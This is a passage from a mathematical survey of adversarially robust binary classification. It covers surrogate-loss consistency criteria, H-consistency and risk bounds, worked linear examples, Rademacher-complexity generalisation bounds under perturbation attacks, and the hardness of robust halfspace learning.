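Condition (19) requires that, when both labels are equally likely, some nonzero score has a strictly lower expected loss than a score of zero, so its left side must be less than $\Phi(0)$. All four losses have $\Phi(0)=1$. The left side is $\tfrac12$ for the $\rho$-margin loss, which satisfies the condition, and 1 for the hinge, logistic and sigmoid losses, which don't. A sigmoid shifted to the right satisfies it. For $\Phi_\tau(t)=1/(1+e^{t-\tau})$ with $\tau=1$, the left side is $\tfrac12$ and $\Phi_\tau(0)$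 is about 0.73.

Meunier and colleagues found in 2022 that adversarial calibration depends on how the loss behaves on inputs where both classes are equally likely. To be calibrated under attack, a loss must also be calibrated without an attacker, and zero must not minimise $\Phi(s)+\Phi(-s)$. These conditions are also sufficient if $\Phi$ is non-increasing and strictly decreasing near zero. Meunier and colleagues could not prove consistency, but they conjectured it for shifted sigmoid-type losses. Natalie Frank and Jonathan Niles-Weed proved the full criterion for consistency a year later in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*.

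The proof that (19) is necessary uses inputs spread uniformly over a ball of radius $\gamma/2$ around the origin, with both labels equally likely everywhere. The attacker can then move any input to any other. Let $h_n$ be $1/n$ at the origin and $-1/n$ elsewhere. The attacker can move every input to a point where $h_n$ has the wrong sign, so the robust error of $h_n$ is 1, while that of a constant function is $\tfrac12$. The surrogate risk of $h_n$ is $\Phi(-1/n)$, which tends to $\Phi(0)$. If (19) fails, no function has a surrogate risk below $\Phi(0)$, so the surrogate risk of $h_n$ tends to the minimum while its robust error stays at 1.

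For the other direction, let the attacker commit to one attack before seeing the classifier. The attack moves each example by at most $\gamma$, and the attacker chooses it to make the lowest ordinary surrogate risk on the moved data as high as possible. A minimax theorem states that this highest value equals the lowest supremum-based risk of any function. Now let the supremum-based risk of $h_n$ tend to its lowest value. The ordinary surrogate risk of $h_n$ on the moved data lies between two quantities with the same limit, which has two consequences:

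- On the moved data, $h_n$ comes arbitrarily close to the lowest ordinary surrogate risk.
- In the limit, the committed attack costs $h_n$ as much surrogate loss as the worst attack on it.

Condition (19) implies that scores in some interval $[-c,c]$ have a conditional surrogate regret above a fixed positive number that doesn't depend on $\eta$, so by the first consequence such scores are rare on the moved data. If some attack defeats a positive example, the example's worst surrogate loss is at least $\Phi(0)$, and by the second consequence its loss at the moved point $x'$ is nearly as large. That rules out $h_n(x')>c$. Since scores in $[-c,c]$ are rare, $h_n(x')$ is almost always below $-c$, so the committed attack already causes the error. In the limit, the robust error of $h_n$ therefore equals its ordinary error on the moved data. That ordinary error tends to its lowest possible value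 because (19) also implies consistency without an attacker. No function has a robust error below that value, which completes the proof.

Meunier and colleagues object to counting a zero score as an error for both labels, as $\ell_\gamma$ does. At a single balanced input with no attacker, the zero function minimises every convex surrogate but has an error of 1, so under this rule no convex loss would be consistent even in ordinary classification. They assign a label to the score zero instead. This change doesn't affect the results on adversarial consistency. The functions $h_n$ never score zero, and the second half of the proof works under either rule. In the negative theorem for linear classes, tiny multiples of a function that changes sign at $x_0$ can replace the zero function, and $f(t)\ge\tfrac12$ still holds for every $t>0$.

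### Rates over all functions

Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, turned the criterion into inequalities. Let $\eta^*$ be the probability of the label $+1$ on the data as the optimal committed attack leaves them, and suppose that $|\eta^*-\tfrac12|\ge\alpha$ almost everywhere. This is Massart's condition for the attacked data. If $C^*_\Phi(\tfrac12-\alpha)<\Phi(0)$, then for every measurable $h$

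$$R_\gamma(h)-R^*_\gamma(\mathcal H_{\text{all}})\ \le\ \frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\Phi(0)-C^*_\Phi(\frac12-\alpha)}\Big(R_{\tilde\Phi}(h)-R^*_{\tilde\Phi}(\mathcal H_{\text{all}})\Big).\tag{20}$$

If a loss satisfies (19), $\alpha$ can be set to $0$, and the bound then holds for all distributions. The bound has no minimizability gaps because the proof compares $h$ with the best function on the attacked data, not with the best conditional risk on the original data.

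The constant 2.62 comes from balancing two cases. Let $D=\Phi(0)-C^*_\Phi(\tfrac12-\alpha)$, and consider a positive example that is misclassified under the worst attack but not under the committed attack, so that its score at the moved point is positive. A parameter $t$ between 0 and 1 sets the cutoff between large and small scores. If the score is large, the surrogate loss is higher under the worst attack than under the committed one by at least $tD$. If it is small, the conditional surrogate risk at the moved point exceeds its minimum by at least $(1-t)D$. The factors in the two cases are $1/(tD)$ and $(1+1/(1-t))/D$. They are equal at $t=(3-\sqrt5)/2$, where both are $(3+\sqrt5)/(2D)\approx2.62/D$.

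Frank does not claim that the constant is the best possible. For the $\rho$-margin loss, (20) gives a factor of 5.24, whereas Frank and Niles-Weed had proved a factor of 1. For the hinge loss, (20) can be compared with the low-noise bound (17). The proof of (17) uses only constant functions, so the bound also holds over $\mathcal H_{\text{all}}$ with $S=1$ (own derivation).

| Noise constant | Hinge factor in (20) | Hinge factor in (17) |
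|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.24 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 13.1 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 131 | 25.5 |

The factor in (17) is smaller, but (17) contains the gaps and restricts the noise before the attack, whereas (20) restricts the noise after it. In the example of two overlapping balls, with inputs at $\pm0.05$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the labels have no noise, so (17) applies with $\beta=\tfrac12$. But every optimal committed attack makes the two labels equally likely at each moved input, so $\alpha=0$ and (20) gives no useful bound for the hinge loss. Frank leaves open which conditions on the original data guarantee Massart's condition after the attack, except when the best robust error is zero.

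In that exceptional case, the lowest surrogate risk over all functions is also zero, so the inequality $R_\gamma(h)\le R_{\tilde\Phi}(h)$ implies that all four losses are consistent over $\mathcal H_{\text{all}}$. Meunier and colleagues had proved this consistency, without a rate, for every margin loss that is calibrated in ordinary classification.

Another theorem covers convex losses when $\eta^*$ comes arbitrarily close to $\tfrac12$ but equals it with probability zero. This condition holds when the best robust classifier is essentially unique. Frank's example has two normal distributions of equal variance, one for each label. The optimal attack moves each towards the other by $\gamma$, and the theorem applies if $\gamma$ is less than half the distance between the means. When $\gamma$ equals half that distance, the two attacked distributions coincide and consistency fails.

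The bound in this case shrinks slowly, roughly like the square root of the surrogate excess error, as (17) did once a few ambiguous inputs were allowed for. For standard deviation 1, means at distance 1 and $\gamma=0.1$, the theorem guarantees an excess robust error below 0.69 when the hinge excess error is 0.0001 (own calculation), and below 0.25 when it is 0.00001. Frank attributes part of the large constant to the method of proof.

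Frank says the paper is the first to give surrogate risk bounds for the risks most common in adversarial training. This is true only of bounds without gaps, because the H-consistency bounds of 2022 already covered the supremum-based hinge and sigmoid losses under low noise. Frank mentions H-consistency results for specific adversarial surrogates as related work and leaves open whether the new bounds could improve those results. In their current form, the new bounds are of little use to a learner with a restricted class, because the right side of (20) includes the surrogate's approximation error.

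### Two inputs that a linear function separates

Let the input be $-0.2$ with label $-1$ or $0.2$ with label $+1$, each with probability $\tfrac12$, and let $\gamma=0.1$ and $W=B=1$ (own derivation). The classifier $h(x)=x$ has a robust margin of 0.1 at both inputs, so its robust error is 0. The balls around the inputs are 0.2 apart, so minimizing any of the four losses over all measurable functions also gives a robust error of 0.

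In the linear class, $h(x)=wx+b$ with $w\ge0$ has the robust margins

$$m_+=0.1\,w+b,\qquad m_-=0.1\,w-b.$$

The worst-case margins of the two inputs add up to $0.2\,w$, which is at most 0.2, and the sum is negative when $w$ is negative. With $\rho=1$, the $\rho$-margin risk is therefore at least 0.9 for a classifier that is robustly right on both inputs, but it can fall to 0.5 for one that gets an input wrong, as happened for the inputs at $\pm0.05$ with $\gamma=0.02$. The minimisers of this risk have $0\le w\le1$ and $1-0.1\,w\le|b|\le1$. Each of them predicts the same label at every point the attacker can reach, so its robust error is $\tfrac12$.

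The logistic and sigmoid losses again have $h(x)=x$ as their only minimiser. For the sigmoid loss this follows from the identity, for $w>0$,

$$\tanh(m_+)+\tanh(m_-)=\frac{2\sinh(0.2\,w)}{\cosh(0.2\,w)+\cosh(2b)},$$

whose right side is largest at $w=1$ and $b=0$. Every function $x+b$ with $|b|\le0.9$ minimises the hinge risk, but only those with $|b|<0.1$ are robustly right on both inputs.

The table gives the gap in each case, with $k=1$ for the sigmoid loss. The guarantee is the upper limit on a perfect minimiser's robust error from the low-noise or $\rho$-margin bound, and the last column gives the actual error.

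| Loss | Best risk in class | Average lowest conditional risk | Surrogate gap | Guarantee | Actual robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho$-margin, $\rho=1$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\rho$-margin, $\rho=0.1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\rho$-margin, $\rho=1$, $W=10$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 or 0.5 |
| Logistic | 0.930 | 0.415 | 0.515 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.701 | 0.92 | 0 |

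Again, with $\rho=1$ and $W=1$, the $\rho$-margin loss has the best guarantee of the four losses and is the only one whose minimisers all fail.

Three properties of the setting affect this outcome. Scores in the class are bounded, the same function must score both inputs, and the attacker lowers every margin by $\gamma\|w\|_q$. The first two matter even without an attacker.

### Scores that cannot grow

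The $\rho$-margin loss fails because of the cap on the weights. Raising $W$ from 1 to 10 adds no new decision boundaries, but it allows $h(x)=10x$, whose robust margins are both 1, and this function becomes the only minimiser. Lowering $\rho$ to 0.1 instead has the same effect.

The value of $\rho$ need not be as low as 0.1. A function that gets both inputs right can reach a risk of $1-0.1\,W/\rho$ when $0.1\,W\le\rho$, while a function that gets one input wrong can reach 0.5. The minimisers therefore get both inputs right whenever $\rho<0.2\,W$.

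A smaller bias cap also helps. With $B=0.05$ and $\rho=1$, a classifier that gives up one input reaches a margin of at most 0.15 at the other, so its risk is at least 0.925, while $h(x)=x$ has a lower risk of 0.9. The factor in (10) is then 20, and the guarantee for a perfect minimiser is 1, which is vacuous. Raising $B$ lowers the factor but, on these data, leads to a worse classifier.

Without any cap, the $\rho$-margin loss has no such problem on any distribution (own derivation). Suppose that $\mathcal H$ contains $c\,h$ for every $h$ in it and every $c>0$. Then for every $h\in\mathcal H$ and every distribution

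$$R_\gamma(h)-R^*_\gamma(\mathcal H)\ \le\ R_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(h)-R^*_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(\mathcal H).\tag{21}$$

The proof of (21) scales $h$ by a growing factor $c$, which multiplies its robust margin by $c$. As $c$ grows, the $\rho$-margin loss of $c\,h$ falls to 0 where $h$ has a positive robust margin and stays at 1 elsewhere. The surrogate risk of $c\,h$ therefore tends to $R_\gamma(h)$, so the best surrogate risk in the class is at most the best robust error. It is also at least the best robust error, because $\ell_\gamma\le\tilde\Phi_\rho$, so the two are equal. Subtracting this common value from both sides of $R_\gamma(h)\le R_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(h)$ gives (21).

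Inequality (21) is an H-consistency bound as defined in (3), with $f(t)=t$ and no gap terms. It holds for linear functions with unlimited weights and for networks of any depth with unlimited output weights. For the capped linear class, any $f$ that satisfies (3) has $f(0)\ge\tfrac12$. Inequality (21) does not conflict with the 2021 theorem that no continuous margin loss is consistent for $\mathcal H_{\text{unit}}$, because $\mathcal H_{\text{unit}}$ fixes the norm of $w$.

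Large weights or a small $\rho$ make the $\rho$-margin loss harder to minimise, because they bring it closer to the adversarial zero-one loss, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. In the example with $\rho=0.1$, the function $h(x)=0.5x+0.5$ has robust margins of 0.55 and $-0.45$. Both margins lie on flat parts of the loss, so gradient descent stops at this function, with a robust error of $\tfrac12$. The supremum-based logistic loss is convex in $w$ and $b$, and gradient descent on it can reach $h(x)=x$ from any starting point.

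### One function for all inputs

Removing the cap does not rescue the convex losses, even without an attacker, because a linear function cannot choose its score at each input separately. Take three inputs on a line (own example):

| Input | Label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | $+1$ | 0.1 |
| $-0.1$ | $-1$ | 0.45 |
| $0.1$ | $+1$ | 0.45 |

The best linear classifier separates the two inputs near zero and has an error of 0.1. For the function $10x$, the hinge loss is 0 at these two inputs but 11 at the outlier, so its risk is 1.1. The constant $h=1$ is the only linear minimiser of the hinge risk, at 0.9, but its error is 0.45. The $\rho$-margin loss with $\rho=1$ gives $10x$ a risk of 0.1, the lowest possible, because this loss is at most 1, even at the outlier. The class of all functions can fit the three inputs separately, and for that class the hinge loss is consistent when there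 is no attacker.

This problem also explains why criterion (19) is not enough for a restricted class. Take the functions $x\mapsto wx$ with any real $w$ and no attacker, and let the input be 0.01 with label $-1$ (probability 0.52) or 1 with label $+1$ (probability 0.48). Negative $w$ is best, with an error of 0.48. The shifted sigmoid with $\tau=1$ passes (19), but its risk is about 0.39 at $w=7$ and above 0.47 for every negative $w$ (own calculation), so its minimisers have an error of 0.52. The risk at $w=7$ is low because the loss at the input 0.01 is only about 0.74, although the prediction there is wrong. The $\rho$-margin loss avoids this because it already has its largest value at zero, a fact the proof of (21) uses.

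Long and Servedio (2013), in *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*, noticed the same conflict between consistency over all functions and performance in a linear class. In their experiment, a linear rule assigned each of 10,000 training inputs in 100 dimensions to one of ten classes. They trained linear scoring functions with two losses:

- A loss of the logistic type, which scores each class separately and is consistent over all functions, gave an average test accuracy of 87.5%.
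- The Crammer–Singer loss, which asks only that the right class beat every other by a margin of 1 and is not consistent over all functions, gave 94.4%.

They also proved that the difference can persist with unlimited data. Their distribution has eight classes, one for each of eight equally spaced points on a circle. Four of the points have probability 0.2 each and the other four have 0.05. Some linear scoring functions classify every point correctly, but those that minimise the logistic-type loss misclassify all four less probable points, for an error of 0.2. Minimising that loss fits the probability of each class, which pushes down the scores of neighbouring classes, but a correct linear classifier has to leave those scores fairly high. *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-consistency* (2025) describes the same contrast for the cross-entropy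 loss, the usual training loss for multi-class networks.

Long and Servedio proved that if a class is closed under scaling and one of its members makes no error, then minimising the Crammer–Singer loss within the class drives the error to zero. With two labels, this loss is the hinge loss of the difference between the two scores. Their proof multiplies the perfect classifier by a large constant, as the proof of (21) does, and the same argument works with an attacker (own derivation). If some $h$ in the class has a positive robust margin on almost every example, the surrogate risk of $c\,h$ tends to zero as $c$ grows for all four losses, and consistency follows from $R_\gamma(h)\le R_{\tilde\Phi}(h)$. Without caps, all four losses therefore succeed on the inputs $\pm0.2$.

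For the capped linear class, minimizability gaps need not vanish when some member of the class makes no error. With no attacker, the inputs $\pm0.2$, $W=B=1$ and $\rho=1$, the classifier $h(x)=x$ makes no error, but the $\rho$-margin gap is 0.5 and the hinge gap is 0.8 (own calculation). The effect of the cap is easy to overlook. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) derives realizable H-consistency from H-consistency bounds in ordinary classification by arguing that the gaps vanish whenever some member of the class makes no error.

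A learner can also change the scores and keep the same decision boundaries. *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency* (Zhang and Agarwal, 2020) shows that the hinge and logistic losses that treat each class separately can recover a correct model if the learner minimises them over a better-chosen class of scoring functions. For linear models, Zhong describes this larger class as consisting of piecewise linear functions. Raising $W$ in the two-input example is a simple version of this remedy.

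### What the attacker adds

For a general radius $\gamma<0.2$, the largest robust margin that a linear function can have at both inputs is $W(0.2-\gamma)$, so the $\rho$-margin loss with $B\ge\rho$ chooses correctly when

$$\rho<2W(0.2-\gamma).$$

For $W=1$, this upper limit on $\rho$ is 0.4 without an attacker, 0.2 at $\gamma=0.1$ and 0.02 at $\gamma=0.19$. The attack therefore makes a bad choice of $\rho$ more likely, but the loss fails at $\rho=1$ even without an attacker.

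The attacker affects convex losses differently. When $\gamma<0.2$, a larger $w$ still raises the sum of the two robust margins, and $h(x)=x$ minimises the logistic loss. When $\gamma>0.2$, the balls overlap and, as in the earlier example of overlap, the only minimiser is $h=0$. The robust error of the logistic minimiser therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at $\gamma=0.2$, while the lowest robust error in the class rises only to $\tfrac12$.

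### The four losses compared

The table collects the verdicts. "Capped" means the linear class with finite $W$ and $B$, and $S=\min\{B,1\}$.

| Loss | All functions, every distribution | Capped class, every distribution | Capped class, low noise | Inputs $\pm0.2$, $\gamma=0.1$, $W=B=1$: robust error of minimisers (best is 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho$-margin | Consistent, factor 1, no gaps | Factor $\rho/\min\{B,\rho\}$, with gaps | Same bound; needs no noise condition | 0.5 for $\rho=1$, 0 for $\rho<0.2$ |
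| Hinge | Not consistent | No bound below $\tfrac12$ | Factor $\frac{1+2\beta}{4\beta S}$, with gaps | 0 or 0.5 |
| Logistic | Not consistent | No bound below $\tfrac12$ | Larger factor (20.7 for $\beta=0.1$, $B=1$), with gaps | 0 |
| Sigmoid | Not consistent | No bound below $\tfrac12$ | Factor $\frac{1+2\beta}{4\beta\tanh(kB)}$, with gaps | 0 |

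## From a finite sample to a guarantee on robust error

The bounds so far take the surrogate estimation error as given. A learner has only a sample of $N$ independent examples $(x_i,y_i)$ and minimises the average surrogate loss on it,

$$\hat R_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(h)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Phi_\rho\big(m_h(x_i,y_i)\big).$$

Let $\hat h$ be the minimiser in the class. Zhong describes how to bound its robust error in two steps. The first step bounds the surrogate estimation error of $\hat h$ by a quantity that shrinks as the sample grows, and the second applies the H-consistency bound. For linear classifiers and 2-norm attacks, both steps have explicit constants.

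### How far a sample can mislead

Let $h^*$ have the lowest surrogate risk in the class. The estimation error of $\hat h$ splits into three differences:

$$R_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(\hat h)-R_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(h^*)=\big[R_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(\hat h)-\hat R_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(\hat h)\big]+\big[\hat R_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(\hat h)-\hat R_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(h^*)\big]+\big[\hat R_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(h^*)-R_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(h^*)\big].$$

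The middle term is at most zero because $\hat h$ minimises the average on the sample. The estimation error is therefore at most twice the largest deviation $|R_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(h)-\hat R_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(h)|$ over the class.

That largest deviation depends on how rich the class is. Its usual measure is the Rademacher complexity. For a set $\mathcal G$ of functions of an example,

$$\mathfrak R_N(\mathcal G)=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i\,g(x_i,y_i)\Big],$$

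where the $\sigma_i$ are independent random signs, $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. It measures how well some member of $\mathcal G$ can match pure noise. A set with a single function has complexity 0. A set that can take every pattern of values between 0 and 1 on the sample has complexity $\tfrac12$, however large $N$ is.

For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\big|R_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(h)-\hat R_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(h)\big|\ \le\ 2\,\mathfrak R_N+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}},\tag{22}$$

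where $\mathfrak R_N$ is the complexity of the set of surrogate losses. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) quotes the same law with a slightly larger last term. The proof has two steps. Changing one example moves the largest deviation by at most $1/N$, so the deviation stays close to its mean, and the last term measures how close. To bound the mean, replace the true risk by the average over a second, imaginary sample. Swapping an example with its counterpart in the other sample changes nothing on average, so each difference can carry a random sign, and each of the two samples then contributes one $\mathfrak R_N$.

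### The complexity of the robust margins

The $\rho$-margin loss changes by at most $1/\rho$ per unit of robust margin, so a contraction inequality of Ledoux and Talagrand bounds the complexity of the losses by $1/\rho$ times that of the robust margins. For the linear class under a 2-norm attack, the robust margins are $y(w\cdot x+b)-\gamma\|w\|_2$, and the supremum in their complexity splits into three parts (own derivation).

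- The weights contribute $\frac WN\,\mathbb E\big\|\sum_i\sigma_iy_ix_i\big\|_2$, which is at most $W/\sqrt N$ because the inputs have norm at most 1.
- The bias contributes $\frac BN\,\mathbb E\big|\sum_i\sigma_iy_i\big|\le B/\sqrt N$.
- The attack contributes $\gamma W$ times the average of $\max\{0,-\frac1N\sum_i\sigma_i\}$. That average is half of $\mathbb E\big|\frac1N\sum_i\sigma_i\big|$, so the contribution is at most $\gamma W/(2\sqrt N)$.

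The complexity of the robust margins is therefore at most $(W+B+\gamma W/2)/\sqrt N$. With $W=B=1$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the numerator is 2.05, and the attack term $\gamma W/2$ contributes only 0.05.

For linear functions without a bias, Awasthi and colleagues proved the same extra term of $\gamma W/(2\sqrt N)$ in their 2020 paper. They also showed that an attack never lowers the complexity. The extra term stays this small only if the norm that limits the weights suits the norm that limits the attack. If the attacker is limited in the $\infty$-norm but the weights in the 2-norm, the term grows by a factor of $\sqrt d$. For the 784 pixels of a small image, that factor is 28, and the extra term in the example rises from 0.05 to 1.4. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* had already shown this dependence on dimension for $\infty$-norm attacks, with a matching lower bound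 up to a constant. In its experiments on images of handwritten digits, the difference between robust training and test error grew with the dimension, and a penalty on the 1-norm of the weights reduced it.

The class $\mathcal H_{\text{lin}}$ avoids the factor $\sqrt d$ because it always bounds the weights in the norm conjugate to the attack norm. For $\infty$-norm attacks, the dimension affects only the ordinary part of the complexity, where $W\sqrt{2\ln(2d)}$ replaces $W$. With 784 input dimensions, this raises the numerator from 2.05 to 4.89.

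### The guarantee in numbers

For 2-norm attacks, the pieces combine to

$$R_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(\hat h)-R^*_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(\mathcal H_{\text{lin}})\ \le\ \frac{4\,(W+B+\gamma W/2)}{\rho\sqrt N}+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.\tag{23}$$

Call the right side $E$. By (10), with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_\gamma(\hat h)-R^*_\gamma(\mathcal H_{\text{lin}})\ \le\ \frac{\rho}{\min\{B,\rho\}}\big(E+M_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(\mathcal H_{\text{lin}})\big)-M_{\ell_\gamma}(\mathcal H_{\text{lin}}).\tag{24}$$

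Take $W=B=1$, $\gamma=0.1$, a million examples and 95% confidence. The factor in front is 1 for every $\rho\le1$. At $\rho=1$ the first term of $E$ is 0.0082 and the second is 0.0027, so $E\approx0.011$. At $\rho=0.1$ the first term is ten times larger, so $E\approx0.085$. A tighter argument gives about 0.007 and 0.044 instead, because $h^*$ doesn't depend on the sample, so bounding its deviation needs no complexity term.

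If training stops at a classifier whose average loss on the sample exceeds the minimum by $\tau$, then $\tau$ is added to $E$.

A simpler guarantee is available without any comparison to the best classifier. Since $\ell_\gamma\le\tilde\Phi_\rho$, the one-sided version of (22) gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $h$ in the class at once,

$$R_\gamma(h)\ \le\ \hat R_{\tilde\Phi_\rho}(h)+\frac{2\,(W+B+\gamma W/2)}{\rho\sqrt N}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.\tag{25}$$

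Awasthi and colleagues state a robust margin bound of this kind. A learner can compute its entire right-hand side, and the bound holds for whatever hypothesis training produces.

The two clusters with 40% label noise from the low-noise example show what (24) adds (own calculation). With $W=2$, $B=1$, $\gamma=0.02$, $\rho=1$ and a million examples, (25) bounds the robust error of $\hat h$ by about 0.43. The learner can't tell from this bound whether the classifier is poor or the labels are noisy. In this example the surrogate gap is 0.024 and $E$ is 0.015, so by (24) the robust error of $\hat h$ is at most 0.039 above that of the best linear classifier, which is 0.4. But drawing this conclusion requires knowing the gap.

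### The trade-off in $\rho$

Lowering $\rho$ raises $E$ but can close the surrogate gap. Both effects appear for $W=B=1$ and $\gamma=0.1$ when the inputs are $\pm0.2$ and each label matches the sign of its input (own calculation). Some linear classifier makes no robust error on these inputs, so the target gap is 0 and the guarantee is $E$ plus the surrogate gap.

| $\rho$ | Surrogate gap | $E$, $N=10{,}000$ | Guarantee | $E$, $N=1{,}000{,}000$ | Guarantee |
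|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.109 | 0.609 | 0.011 | 0.511 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.437 | 0.937 | 0.044 | 0.544 |
| 0.15 | 0.333 | 0.574 | 0.907 | 0.057 | 0.391 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1.667 | none | 0.167 | 0.167 |

With a million examples, $\rho=0.1$ is clearly the best choice. With fewer than about 22,000, the guarantee is better at $\rho=1$, although the minimisers there misclassify one of the two inputs. At $\rho=0.1$, $h(x)=x$ is the only function with zero loss once the sample contains both inputs, so a few examples are enough. The bound is pessimistic because it must hold for every distribution.

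A learner can avoid part of the drawback of a small $\rho$. Raising $W$ to 10 at $B=\rho=1$ also closes the gap and gives $E=0.049$ instead of 0.085. Since only the ratios of $W$, $B$ and $\rho$ matter, lowering $\rho$ and $B$ together can give the same result without raising the factor in (24). This helps only if the good decision boundaries pass near the origin.

The learner doesn't see the gap column, but can still choose $\rho$ using (25). Making the bound hold for five values of $\rho$ at once replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(5/\delta)$, which adds only 0.0003 at a million examples. On these data the bound is then about 0.51 at $\rho=1$ and 0.04 at $\rho=0.1$, where it is lowest among the five values.

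If $\rho$ shrinks at a suitable rate as the sample grows, the robust error of $\hat h$ tends to the best in the class for every distribution (own derivation). This is because the best surrogate risk in the class tends to the best robust error as $\rho$ tends to zero, by the scaling argument behind (21), and $E$ also tends to zero if, for example, $\rho=N^{-1/4}$. No fixed $\rho$ guarantees this convergence of the robust error for the capped class. However, $E$ shrinks slowly. With $\rho=N^{-1/4}$, $W=B=1$ and $\gamma=0.1$, it is still 0.26 at a million examples and 0.08 at a hundred million. The gap between the best surrogate risk and the best robust error shrinks at a rate that depends on the distribution, so there is no general rate for the sum of this gap and $E$.

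### Networks with one hidden layer

For networks, inequality (13) takes the place of (10), but the complexity is much harder to bound, because the robust margin has no formula.

Awasthi and colleagues bound the complexity of the robust margins for one-hidden-layer networks without a bias. With conjugate norms, inputs of norm at most 1 and ReLU units, their bound is

$$\frac{\Lambda W(1+\gamma)}{\sqrt N}\Big(1+\sqrt{d\,(n+1)\ln 36}\Big),$$

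where $n$ is again the number of units. They call the growth with $\sqrt n$ problematic and the dependence on dimension unfortunate. For $\Lambda=5$, $W=1$, $\gamma=0.02$, 784 inputs and 100 units, the numerator is about 2,700 (own calculation). At $\rho=1$ and a million examples the estimation term is then about 11, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1. Getting it down to 0.1 would take about 12 billion examples.

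The second bound replaces the factor in $d$ and $n$ with counts that depend on the data. At each example's worst perturbation, every hidden unit is active, inactive or exactly at the switching point, and the bound depends on how many different patterns of these states the sample can produce. Under certain assumptions, the number of patterns is at most $n$ raised to a power of order $1/\gamma^2$. At $\gamma=0.1$ the exponent is of order 100, so the result is more a direction for research than a usable number.

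*Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* shows that some dependence on dimension is unavoidable for $\infty$-norm attacks when only the spectral norms of the weight matrices are bounded. Its lower bound contains a term proportional to $\gamma\sqrt{d/N}$, whereas without an attacker the dimension enters only through a logarithm. For one hidden layer, the paper also proves an upper bound on the robust error that avoids this term if the first layer's weights have a bounded 1-norm. That bound uses a different loss, which replaces the attacker's problem with a semidefinite programme, a convex problem whose solution overestimates the damage an attack can do. Minimising that loss doesn't control the estimation error of $\tilde\Phi_\rho$, so (13) doesn't apply to its minimiser. *Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025) bounds the adversarial complexity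 of networks whose layers imitate the steps of an optimisation algorithm. It does so by counting how many functions are enough to approximate the class.

The difficulty also occurs in practice. The 2018 paper cites a deep network that, after adversarial training, reached about 96% robust accuracy on its training images but only 47% on new ones.

### Finding the minimiser

Inequality (24) assumes that the learner can minimise the average $\rho$-margin loss, which is not convex and has flat regions where gradient descent can stop. For the linear class, computational hardness is a more serious obstacle. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, study how hard it is to find the linear classifier with the lowest robust error when the labels may be wrong in any pattern. The exact problem is intractable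 for $p$-norm attacks with $p\ge2$, so they require the learner's classifier to withstand only perturbations of radius $(1-\nu)\gamma$ and allow its error to be up to $1+\delta$ times the best error at radius $\gamma$, plus a small constant.

The algorithm repeatedly gives a randomly chosen misclassified example to an online learner. This learner updates its classifier after each mistake and makes a limited number of mistakes on clean data. A run can fail if it picks an example that the best classifier also gets wrong. The chance of avoiding all such examples is exponentially small in the mistake limit, so the algorithm needs exponentially many runs. For 2-norm attacks and fixed $\nu$ and $\delta$, its running time is $2^{O(1/\gamma^2)}$ times a polynomial in the dimension and the inverse of the allowed additive error. With $\nu=\gamma=0.1$, the mistake limit is of order 10,000, so the method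 is impractical.

Little improvement is possible under a standard hypothesis about the hardness of approximating logical satisfiability problems. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) proves a nearly matching lower bound for the 2-norm. For $\infty$-norm attacks, the 2020 paper proves that, for some small $\nu$, no algorithm that outputs a linear classifier with error within a factor of 1.5 of the best runs in time $d^{\,o(1/\gamma^2)}$, even if that time is multiplied by an arbitrary function of $\gamma$.

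This hardness carries over to the $\rho$-margin loss (own derivation). Suppose we train linear functions with no bias and $W=1$ against the radius $(1-\nu)\gamma$, with $\rho=\nu\gamma$. If a weight vector of norm 1 is robustly correct on an example at radius $\gamma$, its margin at the smaller radius is above $\nu\gamma$, so its $\rho$-margin loss there is 0. The lowest average loss is therefore at most the best robust error on the sample at radius $\gamma$. Since the surrogate is never below the adversarial loss, the minimiser's robust error at the smaller radius is also at most this best robust error. A fast algorithm for minimising the $\rho$-margin loss, even to within a factor of 1.5, would therefore contradict the lower bound. The argument needs $\rho$ to be a small fraction of $\gamma W$, and a learner moves towards this regime to close the gap.

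The lower bound does not apply when some linear classifier makes no robust error, or when labels are flipped at random with a fixed probability. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite polynomial-time algorithms for both cases.

### What the sample cannot reveal

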